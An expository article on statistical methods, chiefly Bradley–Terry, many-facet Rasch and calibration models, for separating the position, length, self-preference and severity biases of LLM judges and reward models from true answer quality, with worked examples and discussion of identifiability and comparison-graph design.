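# Estimating the systematic biases of automated graders and reward models from pairwise comparisons

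## What pairwise comparisons can reveal about a grader

An automated grader is a system that scores the answers of language models or picks the better of two. Developers use graders where no answer key exists, for instance to rank chatbots, select training examples or mark essays. A *judge* is a language model that reads a question with one or more answers and returns a score or a verdict. A *reward model* is trained on people's preferences to give any answer a single number, which then serves as the training signal for another model. Both cost far less than human readers, but they have systematic preferences unrelated to quality, and these affect the rankings and trained models that depend on them.

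Statistical methods for studying such preferences are much older than language models. Sports statisticians had to account for home advantage, and examination boards for strict and lenient markers. Most methods for measuring bias in automated graders derive from their work.

### The biases

A judge has a *position effect* when it tends to favor the answer it reads first, or the one it reads second. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4 percent of cases. Judges choosing at random with equal odds would have changed the winner half the time, so noise alone cannot account for the figure.

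*Length bias* is extra credit that a grader gives an answer for being longer or more elaborate. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, and it chose the more elaborate version every time. Obvious filler made it less likely to choose an answer, so it favored apparent substance more than word count. A standard reward model's scores also rose with answer length, with a correlation of 0.533, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025). Longer answers can also be better, so this correlation alone doesn't establish length bias.

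*Self-preference* is the credit a judge gives its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judges' scores with reference scores, such as human ratings, and found self-preference in OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found that Meta's Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. *Family preference* is the same bias towards other models from the judge's developer. Awuni and colleagues estimated it at between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points for the four families in their panel.

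Other distortions concern how a grader uses its scale. *Severity* is how far a grader's absolute scores fall below other graders' scores for the same item. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points, although all 12 tracked the human marks about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. *Scale distortion* means stretching, compressing or unevenly using the scoring scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges clustered their scores towards the middle.

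*Sensitivity*, finally, is the factor by which a judge multiplies differences in quality. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 0.05 to 3.5 for one pool of eight judges. If two models were one unit apart in quality, the most sensitive judge would favour the better one in about 97 percent of comparisons, and the least sensitive would do so in about 51 percent, which is close to guessing.

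All of these biases are hard to measure because a verdict reflects both the grader's bias and the quality of the answers. Awuni and colleagues found this problem with the natural measure of family preference, which is how much more support a judge gives its own family's answers than other families' answers. On that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and another family, Yi, hardly at all. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest, and across the four families the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. About half of Qwen's apparent favouritism came from the quality of its answers.

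### The Bradley–Terry model

Separating the two takes a model of how verdicts arise. The usual one dates back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and has its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each item has one number, its quality score *s*. An item can be a single answer, or a whole language model represented by its answers. If *p* is the probability that item *i* beats item *j*, the model assumes that

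log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

The left side is the *log-odds* of a win. The log-odds are −1.10 for a 25 percent chance, 0 for an even chance, 1.10 for a 75 percent chance and 2.20 for a 90 percent chance. Log-odds can take any value, so the sum of a quality difference and a bias always corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B in 75 percent of comparisons, and B to C in two thirds of them. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and their logarithms are 1.10 and 0.69. If C's score is set to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The model then predicts that A will beat C with log-odds of 1.79, which means odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent, even though the calculation used no comparisons between A and C.

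If A beat C only 60 percent of the time, no three scores could reproduce the results. The model's main weakness is that it cannot represent such cases. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of rock-paper-scissors, where the preferences run in a circle and no ranking exists. It also points out that 30 items form 435 pairs, each with its own probability, and that the model describes them all with 29 free numbers. Having so few numbers to estimate makes it possible to rank the items from relatively few comparisons. But it is a strong assumption that these numbers are enough, and everything below about separating bias from quality depends on it.

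Reward models use the same equation. In the standard recipe, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, a developer collects pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, then trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The difference between the two scores represents the log-odds of the preference. A single function computes every score from the text, whereas a ranking of chatbots would fit a separate score for each chatbot.

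### What the scores leave open

Pairwise comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant. Adding 10 to every score in the example gives A 11.79, B 10.69 and C 10, but leaves every difference, and so every predicted probability, unchanged. Analysts choose the constant by convention, often so that the scores sum to zero (here about 0.96, −0.14 and −0.83). The choice doesn't affect the ranking. But if one grader takes the same amount off every item and another is lenient, no number of comparisons can show which is stricter, because both pick the same winners.

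A more serious gap appears when no comparisons link some items to the others. Suppose D beats E in 90 percent of comparisons, but no one compares either of them with A, B or C. The scores of D and E must then differ by 2.20, but the comparisons don't determine where the pair sits relative to the other three items. D may be far above A or far below C. The *comparison graph* has a point for each item and a line between any two items that a grader has compared. If every point can be reached from every other along the lines, the graph is connected and the items share a scale. If the graph is in separate pieces, there is no basis for rating the items of one piece against those of another, as Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, following a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. Comparing C with D, or any other pair with one item from each piece, would join the two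 pieces.

An assumption about how scores depend on features can sometimes connect alternatives that the comparisons leave unconnected. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four alternatives whose quality depends only on two features, each present or absent. Comparing the alternative that has both features with the one that has neither gives log-odds equal to the sum of the two feature weights. Comparing the two alternatives that have one feature each gives the difference of the weights. The sum and difference determine both weights, and therefore the scores of all four alternatives on one scale, even though the comparison graph is in two pieces. Reward models rely on the same kind of assumption. People compare answers to the same question, which leaves the graph in at least as many pieces as there are questions, and only the shared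 scoring function connects them. Any part of the reward that depends only on the question still cancels out of every difference between two answers' scores.

These cases all concern *identifiability*. A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the outcome probabilities. Fang and colleagues stress that identifiability depends on both the model and its comparison graph. For example, when the scores must sum to zero, the Bradley–Terry model is identifiable if and only if the graph is connected. The definition assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, as if the judge had ruled on every pair in the graph infinitely often. A parameter that is unidentifiable under that assumption can't be determined from real data either.

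### Giving the bias its own column

A simple test shows whether a bias is identifiable. The Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds that the first-named item wins from a weighted sum of the columns in a table called the design matrix. Each comparison is a row, with 1 in the first-named item's column, −1 in its opponent's column and 0 elsewhere. The weights on these columns are the items' quality scores. A bias enters as an extra column, a *covariate*, with its own coefficient. The *position effect* is the amount a judge adds to an answer's log-odds of winning when that answer is shown first, and the *length coefficient* is the amount it adds per unit of extra length.

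Take A, B and C again, let A be a long answer and the others short, and note which answer the judge read first:

| Comparison | A | B | C | Length | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, A first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A against B, B first | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B against C, B first | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A against C, A first | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The length column is a copy of column A, so we can move any amount from A's quality to the length coefficient without changing any prediction. A quality of 1.79 with no length bias fits exactly as well as a quality of 0.79 with a length coefficient of 1. The comparisons measure only the total, 1.79, which is A's *apparent quality* (its quality plus any bias attached to it). If the three answers all had different lengths, the length column would no longer be a copy, but it would still be a weighted sum of the quality columns. Xu,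 Zeng and colleagues prove that the same holds for any feature that is fixed for each item when each item has a free score.

The order column, by contrast, cannot be written as a combination of the quality columns. The first two rows match in every quality column, so any combination of those columns gives both rows the same value, but the order column has 1 in one row and −1 in the other. The position effect is therefore identifiable here, for much the same reason that a football league can measure home advantage when teams play each other home and away.

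A bias coefficient is identifiable only if its column is not a combination of the quality columns and the other bias columns in the model. A computer can check this by finding the rank of the matrix, which is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, any column that the remaining ones can reproduce. The three quality columns above have rank 2 because they sum to zero, which is why the qualities have a free additive constant. Adding the order column raises the rank to 3, and adding length leaves it there. Xu, Zeng and colleagues ran the check on sets of 30 answers, with one column for elaboration and one for order, and got a rank of 30 from 32 columns. The two missing dimensions correspond to the additive constant and the elaboration coefficient. For position bias, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the test reduces to whether the graph is connected and the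 order column is not a combination of the quality columns. It also gives a quick way to check this from the cycles in the graph.

The matrix contains no verdicts, so an evaluator can run the test before collecting any. But the result is only as reliable as the choice of columns. A single order column assumes that the judge favours the first answer by the same amount in every pair. If the effect varied from pair to pair, the model would need more columns, and each would have to pass the test.

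### What more data can and cannot repair

An estimate can be wrong for reasons that look alike in a table of results but need different remedies. The usual reason is too little data, which more comparisons of the same kind will fix. If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the estimated log-odds of 1.10 have a standard error of 0.23. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the standard error is 0.023.

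The second problem is one-sided data. If A wins all 20 of its comparisons, raising its score always makes that result more probable, so the best-fitting score is infinite. Hunter sets out Ford's general argument that if one group of items wins every comparison against the rest, doubling the strength of every item in that group always improves the fit, so there is no best fit. A finite and unique estimate exists only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Cai and colleagues point out that passing the rank test does not rule out this problem. Estimates of bias can also be infinite. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer in every one of its equal-content pairs, so its length coefficient has no finite estimate from those pairs alone, even though the bias is very clear.

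More data usually fixes this too, because most items that have won every comparison eventually lose one. An item with a 99 percent chance of winning each comparison has an 82 percent chance of winning 20 in a row and less than a 1 percent chance of winning 500. Until then, an evaluator can report ranks and head-to-head results and use the size of the scores only as a diagnostic. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas written by language models, settled on this approach in advance. The alternative is to add a penalty or a statistical prior that pulls scores towards zero. This always gives finite scores, but Li and Xu warn that with one-sided data their size depends mainly on the strength of the penalty.

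Collecting more of the same data does not fix non-identifiability. A million further comparisons among A, B and C would repeat the four rows in the table, and the length column would still be a copy of column A. We could estimate A's apparent quality to several decimal places and still not know how much of it was actual quality and how much was length bias. A different kind of comparison would help, such as the same content at two lengths. So would an assumption about how quality relates to length, or an *anchor*, which is a comparison or score from a trusted source such as a human reader. A penalty hides the problem here too, because it picks one of the equally good ways to divide A's apparent quality, and the software reports the result like any other estimate.

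Many evaluations avoid these questions by leaving bias out of the model and counting wins. This does more harm as the data grows. Suppose B is better than A by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, but the judge adds 1.0 to A for its length. A then appears better by 0.6 and wins about 65 percent of the time. After 10 comparisons, a typical 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead is −0.7 to 1.9, which includes the true value of −0.4. After 100, it is about 0.2 to 1.0. After 10,000, it is 0.56 to 0.64, and the evaluator is almost certain that the worse item is better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove the general version of this result for a closely related model. If bias favors the worse of two items by more than the difference in their quality, counting wins ranks them in the wrong order, and collecting more comparisons does not correct it.

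Xu, Tan and colleagues found the same problem with sensitivity. They simulated verdicts from judges of unequal sensitivity, with 500 data sets for each setting, and fitted a standard Bradley–Terry model that treats all judges alike. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true scores less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew with the number of comparisons, because the intervals kept narrowing around estimates that stayed wrong. A model with a separate sensitivity for each judge kept its coverage close to 95 percent, but the data had been generated from that same model, an advantage it would not have with real judges. Asking one judge the same question many times does not solve the problem either. In the essay study, Sunkavalli found that one or two calls per essay already gave most judges a stable mark, and that averaging more calls brought the mark no closer to the human one.

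## Strict and lenient graders: linking scores through shared items

Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal a grader's severity, but absolute scores can, provided that the graders have scored some of the same items. The items here are single texts, such as essays or summaries, except in two benchmarks that rank whole models. In the simplest model, grader *j* gives item *i*

score = *s*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ + noise

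where *s* is the item's quality and *c* the grader's severity. When one grader scores two items, its severity cancels out of the difference between the scores, which leaves the difference in quality. When two graders score one item, the quality cancels instead and leaves the difference in severity.

Suppose grader 1 gives essay P 70 points and essay Q 60, while grader 2 gives essay R 65 and essay S 50. If the graders are equally strict, P is the best of the four. If grader 2 is 15 points stricter, R is worth 80 on grader 1's scale and is better than P. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly. Now suppose grader 2 also gives Q 45. If there is no noise, grader 2 must be 15 points stricter, so R is worth 80 and S 65 on grader 1's scale, and the order is R, P, S, Q. Averaging each essay's raw scores would still put P first, with 70 to R's 65.

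Graders can also be linked through a chain. If grader 3 shares an essay with grader 2 and turns out to be 5 points more lenient, then it is 10 points stricter than grader 1, even if graders 1 and 3 have no essay in common.

In general, all the qualities and severities can be placed on one scale only if the graders and items form a connected network, with a point for every grader and every item and a line for every score. To see why, suppose two different sets of qualities and severities predict the same scores. Wherever a grader has scored an item, the item's quality and the grader's severity must differ between the two sets by the same amount, or the predicted score would change. That amount is therefore the same throughout any connected piece of the network. If the whole network is connected, only one constant remains free, and setting the average severity to zero fixes it. If the network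 is in two pieces, each has its own constant, and low scores in one piece could mean strict graders or poor items. The Bradley–Terry model has the same condition, because each score's row in the design matrix has a 1 in the item's column and a −1 in the grader's, as if the item had played a match against the grader.

A connected network can still give poor estimates. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimated difference in severity between two graders has a standard error of about 7 points with one shared essay and 2.2 with ten. Errors also add up when two graders are linked only through a chain of other graders.

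### Calibrating a panel

Ronald Fisher fitted this additive model to crop trials in 1940. In *Calibration with confidence* (2015), MacKay, Kenna and colleagues apply it to panels that assess grant proposals or research. Their method finds the qualities and severities that best fit the observed scores, giving more weight to scores in which the assessor declared more confidence. They prove that the solution is unique only if the network is connected. They warn against the common shortcut of shifting every assessor's scores to the same average, which penalizes assessors who happened to receive better proposals.

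They measure how well the network is connected with μ₂, an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the network. The most that errors in the scores can distort the results is proportional to 1/√μ₂. In their small examples, μ₂ is 0.42 for a panel in which all assessors overlap, 0.18 for a more loosely linked panel and 0 for a disconnected one. The bound is therefore about one and a half times as large for the loosely linked panel as for the fully overlapping one.

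MacKay and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated items and 15 assessors, with severities that varied as much as the items' true values. Averaging two scores per item missed the true value by about 10 points out of 100, and reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item. Fisher's method reached 6 points with only two or three, and the confidence weights reduced the error by about one more point.

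The evidence from real scores was weaker. In data adapted from a university's grant competition, 11 assessors graded 43 proposals, with two assessors for each. The estimated biases ranged from 25 points too low to 18 too high, and the calibrated top ten shared only five proposals with the top ten by plain averages. But the method had to estimate 53 parameters from 86 scores. A formal comparison of the models slightly favored plain averaging but was inconclusive, and only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten.

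### Graders that stretch the scale

Some graders spread their scores more widely than others. A *stretch factor* *a* for each grader represents this:

score = *a*ⱼ*s*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ + noise

Stretch corresponds to a judge's sensitivity in pairwise verdicts. One shared item is no longer enough to link the graders. If grader 1's scale is the reference, essay Q gives only one equation, 45 = 60*a* − *c*, for grader 2's two unknowns, the stretch *a* and the severity *c*. Both *a* = 1 with *c* = 15 and *a* = 2.5 with *c* = 105 satisfy it, but the first solution puts R at 80, ahead of P, and the second puts R at 68, behind P.

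A second shared essay gives the missing equation. If grader 1 reads S and gives it 62, then 2 points on grader 1's scale correspond to 5 on grader 2's, so the stretch is 2.5 and P is the best essay after all. If Q and S were equally good, the second equation would only repeat the first. When they are nearly equal, as here, a small change in one score can change the ranking. If grader 1 had given S one more point, the stretch would have been 1.67 and R would have been at 72, ahead of P again. Shared items are therefore more useful when they are far apart in quality.

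*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) extends the rule to whole panels. Each grader starts as a separate group, and two groups merge whenever they have scored at least two of the same items. If one group ends up covering every item, and no two items are equally good, then noise-free scores determine all the qualities up to a common shift and scale. Once graders 1 and 2 have merged, a new grader can join them by sharing one essay with grader 1 and another with grader 2.

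The theorem has a converse that covers only the worst case. For any network that fails the test, Tan and colleagues construct a set of qualities that the scores cannot determine, but other sets may still be recoverable from the same network. For example, if four graders score six essays and each pair of graders shares a different essay, no groups merge, but the 12 scores still determine all 12 free numbers for almost any set of qualities.

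In a simulated conference with 1,000 papers, 1,000 reviewers and five papers per reviewer, the calibration method identified 80 percent of the best tenth of papers, and averaging identified 39 percent. The simulated reviewers followed the shift-and-stretch model exactly, apart from noise. On real peer-graded homework, with teaching assistants' marks as the standard, the calibration method identified the better half with 82.2 percent precision, compared with 80.9 percent for averaging. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, point out that people's scores often violate both the additive and shift-and-stretch models, which may be why the advantage on the homework was small.

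### The many-facet Rasch model

Many scales have only a few grades. A fixed deduction then makes little sense, since a strict grader cannot take a point off an item that already has the lowest grade. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre set out in 1989, puts severity on the log-odds scale instead. For each grade *k* above the lowest,

log( *P*(grade *k*) / *P*(grade *k* − 1) ) = *s*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ − τₖ

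The *threshold* τₖ is the quality at which a grader of zero severity is equally likely to give grade *k* and the grade below it. When graders mark several criteria, such as grammar and argument, the model also subtracts a term for how hard it is to score well on each.

On a scale from 1 to 4 with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a grader with zero severity gives an item of quality 1 a grade of 4 about 41 percent of the time, and the item's average grade is 3.2. With a severity of 1, the chance of a 4 falls to 13 percent and the average to 2.5. Severity still cancels when one grader scores two items, and quality still cancels when two graders score the same item, so the network condition still applies.

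The basic model has no stretch factor and uses the same thresholds for all graders, so it cannot represent a grader that bunches its scores in the middle. Separate thresholds for each grader allow this, but estimating them takes more data.

### Severity in language-model graders

In Sunkavalli's essay audit, all 12 judges scored every essay three times, which made the network as connected as possible. Plain averages therefore showed how severe each judge was, and the Rasch model put the judges in the same order. The most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored on average 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1 percent of the score range, whereas the judges spanned 15 to 33 percent.

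Such gaps matter most when a score has to clear a fixed mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed under the human marks but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated each judge's average gap from 100 essays with human marks and subtracted it. This cut Nova Lite's wrongful fails to 10 percent of all essays but raised its wrongful passes from 1 to 16 percent. Across the panel, the typical error fell only from 191 points to 160. Adding a stretch factor lowered it to 154, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. So most of the error came from disagreement over particular essays, including any mistakes in the human marks.

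Severity can also distort a ranking when different judges score different models. For *GIM*, Meta's 820-problem benchmark, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five judges score the answers of 53 model configurations. The judges' raw averages differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After adjustment with one severity term per judge, any single judge's scores placed a configuration within three ranks of its position under the full panel. A developer can therefore add a new model to the leaderboard with one inexpensive judge, as long as that judge belongs to the calibrated panel.

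In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with people, using social media comments that people had rated for hate speech on ten questions. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity on the same scale. All nine models were less severe than the median human, which here means they rated comments as hateful more readily.

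Putting judges on a common scale does not guarantee that they agree with people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to the ratings of 17 open-weight judges and another to those of eight people, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The judges' estimates of quality were very consistent (reliability 0.95) but correlated only weakly with the human estimates (0.37). Part of the gap came from weak raters in both panels, since the rank correlation was 0.69 with only the larger judges and the three human experts. Each model had already removed differences in severity within its panel, so those differences cannot explain the rest.

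### When one severity number is not enough

A single severity number is accurate only if a grader takes the same amount off everything, and these audits give good reason to doubt that graders do. Sachdeva and Boudol checked each of their nine models on each of the ten questions, and in 30 of the 90 combinations the model's severity differed significantly from its overall level. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly more severe. For one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring grades fell by almost half. On the three most extreme questions, the thresholds were out of order, so some middle grades were never the most likely choice for any comment.

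Severity may also vary with an item's quality. In the Brazilian essay data, judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human marks on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The judges may be compressing the scale, but errors in the human marks can also produce this pattern. Some essays are in the top fifth only because a human marker was generous, so an accurate judge would score them lower too. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them by one human rater's marks and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The compression remained in two of the four sets, was absent from one and reversed in the last.

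Replacing a judge with a newer version can change scores in ways that a severity correction cannot undo. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight judges gave the same machine learning proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which is mostly the kind of shift that a severity term can correct. With Gemma, the gap between versions had opposite signs for weaker and stronger proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, so no recalibration can rank them, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each. Even where the new scores still varied, a single conversion from old scores to new ones removed the average gap but less than 8 percent of the variation between proposals.

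Zhang and Yang therefore propose a trial of about 200 calls on known items before a new version goes into use. The trial checks, in order, whether the scores still vary, whether the ranking of the items has changed by more than repeated calls would explain, and whether there is a uniform shift to correct. It has to use the same task and prompt as the real evaluation, because the results can depend on both. Mistral Small 3.2 still separated good code from bad in a code review test, and rewording the prompt for the proposals restored some of the variation in its scores.

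### Fitting scores and comparisons together

Scores and pairwise verdicts can both inform the same estimates of quality. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines a Rasch model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and gives the two equal weight. The paper applies this method to MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and treats whole models as the items. Both parts share the models' qualities, while severity affects only the scores and position affects only the comparisons. Two groups of models that no judge has compared with each other can therefore be placed on one scale if the same judge has scored both. The method also assumes that a unit of quality has the same effect on a score as on a verdict.

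| Term | Estimate (log-odds) | Printed 95% interval | Effect on an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | Answer shown first wins 46% |
| Length, per standardized unit | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | Longer answer wins 54% |
| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | None | Same-family answer wins 60% |

Katoch and colleagues describe these biases as significant, but as printed, only the length estimate clearly supports that. The interval for position, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero. Its upper limit may be missing a minus sign, because the position estimate lies exactly halfway between −0.253 and −0.076, just as the length estimate lies halfway between its own limits. With the minus sign, the interval would exclude zero.

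The same-family estimate has no interval, and it is unclear what identifies it. The paper describes the verdicts as GPT-4's, although it also reports variation between judges. If GPT-4 was the only judge, the family column would be the sum of the quality columns for OpenAI's models, and comparisons alone could not separate favoritism from quality. The scores could help only if we assume that GPT-4 doesn't favor its own family when it marks answers one at a time. Otherwise the estimate would depend on the fitting procedure's penalty on large values. The corrected ranking also casts doubt on the estimate, because removing a credit of 0.411 should lower the models that received it, but the paper reports that models from the judge's provider had the largest upward corrections.

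Across the whole ranking, the correction changes the order of about one pair of models in ten (the Kendall correlation with the plain Bradley–Terry order is 0.80). In simulations with known qualities, the joint model needed fewer comparisons than win rates or average scores to recover the true order in almost all settings. MT-Bench has no known true order to compare with, and Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that systematic testing is still needed to establish whether such corrected scores measure the intended ability.

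## Position preference and the comparisons that reveal it

A judge's severity cancels out when it compares two answers, but its preference for the first or second position does not. Cai and colleagues measured this preference in the first stage of DIAL, a method that later adds a limited number of human verdicts. They had 22 language models compare pairs of answers from three public collections (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM), with each pair shown in both orders. After dropping one judge that declared a tie in more than half of cases, they had over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges (18 open-weight models and three commercial ones). The items are the language models that wrote the answers, with 20 in Chatbot Arena, six in MT-Bench and five in PandaLM.

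DIAL gives each judge its own quality scores *s* and a single position effect *b*. The log-odds that item *i* beats item *j* are

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* if the judge reads *i* first

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* if the judge reads *j* first

The first of two equally good answers wins 60 percent of the time when the position effect *b* is 0.4, and 40 percent when *b* is −0.4. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver introduced this model in 1977. They wrote it in terms of strengths (the exponentials of the scores) and multiplied the first item's strength by a constant. An effect of 0.4 corresponds to a constant of 1.49. Standard statistical software, such as the package in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), can fit the model.

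### How a triangle gives the effect away

Suppose a judge with a position effect of 0.4 gives answers A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The judge reads A before B, B before C, and A before C. The log-odds that the first answer wins are then 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4, so the evaluator sees win rates of about 71, 71 and 80 percent.

If position had no effect, A's lead over C would equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 1.8. The direct comparison gives 1.4. The sum includes two bonuses for going first and the direct comparison includes one, so the difference of 0.4 is the position effect. Subtracting it from each of the three log-odds leaves the true gaps in quality, which are 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1.0 between A and C.

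The same calculation works on any cycle in the comparison graph. Going round the cycle, we add up the log-odds that each item beats the next. The quality differences cancel because the cycle ends where it began. Each step also adds the position effect *b* if the judge read that step's starting item before the other, and subtracts *b* if the judge read it second. The total is therefore *b* times a net count, the number of steps that add *b* minus the number that subtract it. In the triangle, the steps from A to B and from B to C each count +1, and the step from C back to A counts −1, so the net count is 1 and the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 0.4.

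Cai and colleagues prove that a judge's scores and position effect are identifiable if and only if its comparison graph is connected and at least one cycle has a nonzero net count. The "if" direction follows from the walk. Dividing that cycle's total by its net count gives *b*. Removing *b* from every comparison leaves an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, whose scores are determined up to the usual constant because the graph is connected.

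For the other half, suppose first that the graph is disconnected. All the scores in one piece can then shift by the same amount relative to those in another without changing any prediction, as they can without a position effect. Now suppose that the graph is connected but every cycle has a net count of zero. We can give one item a head start of 0 and work outwards through the comparisons, making the head start of the item read first 1 larger than its opponent's. Two routes to the same item give it the same head start, because together they form a cycle whose steps cancel. The difference is therefore 1 in every comparison, so adding the head starts to the scores and subtracting 1 from *b* changes no prediction, and the verdicts cannot determine *b*. In the design matrix, the order column is the sum of the quality columns weighted by the head starts.

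### Designs that pass and designs that fail

| Comparisons | Net count | Position effect |
|---|---|---|
| A before B, B before A | 2 | Identifiable |
| A before B, B before C, A before C | 1 | Identifiable |
| A before B, B before C, C before A | 3 | Identifiable |
| A before B, B before C | No cycle | Not identifiable |
| A before B, A before D, C before B, C before D | 0 | Not identifiable |

A pair that the judge compares in both orders forms a cycle of two comparisons. In the example, A's log-odds against B are 0.9 when A comes first and 0.1 when B does. The position effect is half the difference, 0.4, and the quality gap is half the sum, 0.5. Because the model assumes the judge's position effect is the same for every pair, one such pair is enough to separate position from quality across a whole connected graph, even if the judge compares every other pair in only one order.

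A cycle with an odd number of comparisons always reveals the position effect, since an odd number of plus and minus ones cannot add up to zero. An evaluator who shows every pair only in alphabetical order can therefore still recover the effect if the pairs include a triangle. PandaLM's original display order is one-sided in this way, but its data include all ten pairs of its five models, so they contain many triangles. Cycles with an even number of comparisons are less reliable. If a coin toss decides each display order, the plus and minus ones in a cycle of four add up to zero with probability 6/16.

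If the graph of comparisons has no cycles, the position effect can't be estimated unless the judge sees some pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees only A before B and B before C, and the log-odds of it choosing the first answer are 0.9 in both cases. These results fit perfectly if there is no position effect, A is better than B by 0.9, and B is better than C by 0.9. They fit just as well if the three answers are equally good and the position effect is 0.9, or if the effect is 1.4 and C is the best of the three.

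The last design in the table arises when A and C are new candidates, B and D are established baselines, and the evaluator always lists the candidate first. Every cycle then alternates between candidates and baselines, so the steps cancel however many models there are. The position effect is therefore indistinguishable from an equal bonus to every candidate. This bonus doesn't change the order among the candidates, but it biases their estimated lead over the baselines. With a position effect of 0.4, a candidate that is only as good as its baseline wins 60 percent of their comparisons. Reversing the order in one comparison, or comparing two candidates with each other, would separate the position effect from the bonus.

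A set of comparisons can pass the test and still estimate the position effect imprecisely. Suppose an evaluator can collect 900 verdicts on closely matched answers. Splitting them between the two orders of a single pair gives the position effect a standard error of about 0.07. Splitting them among the three comparisons of the alphabetical triangle gives 0.2, because the errors of three log-odds add up while the position effect enters the total only once. Showing C before A, instead of A before C, raises the net count to 3 and lowers the standard error to about 0.07.

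An assumption about the judges can replace the missing comparisons. DIAL assumes that the judges' scores have a common structure, and Cai and colleagues show that the rest of the panel's comparisons can then make up for a judge having too few of its own. In the simplest case, all judges agree on the relative spacing of the items and differ only in sensitivity. If other judges have established that A leads B by 0.5 and C by 1.0, a new judge needs only two comparisons, A against B and A against C, with A shown first in both. Suppose its log-odds of preferring A are 0.9 and 1.4. They rise by 0.5 when the quality gap grows by 0.5, so the judge's sensitivity is 1 and its position effect is the remaining 0.4. These comparisons contain no cycle, and the result depends entirely on the new judge sharing the panel's relative spacing of the three items.

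### Tests with unbalanced display orders

Cai and colleagues simulated four judges and ten items, with one item of each pair appearing first 75 percent of the time. Most of the position effects were between 0.3 and 1.2, and they usually favored the first answer. With 20,000 verdicts in total, the typical error in the estimated effects was 0.039, compared with 0.68 when assuming no position effect.

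In a harder version, each judge also had a random preference between the two items in every pair, beyond what its scores for them could explain. The typical error was 0.37 with 400 verdicts and fell to 0.11 with 12,800. These preferences were the same in both display orders, so comparing verdicts on pairs shown in both orders could still separate them from the effect of position.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on real verdicts from the five judges whose verdicts changed most often with the order, after discarding 95 percent of the swapped comparisons. After calibration on a small set of human votes, DIAL predicted other human votes about as well as it had with balanced data, while a model that ignored display order became markedly worse. On Chatbot Arena, DIAL also remained stable as they reduced the swapped comparisons to none. This is expected from the triangle rule, because 189 of the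 190 possible pairs of models occur there. Adding artificial judges that chose the first answer 90 percent of the time, regardless of its content, further harmed the model that ignored display order but had little effect on DIAL. However, the test measures only the final predictions. It cannot show how accurate the individual estimates of position effects are, because nobody knows the true effects for real judges.

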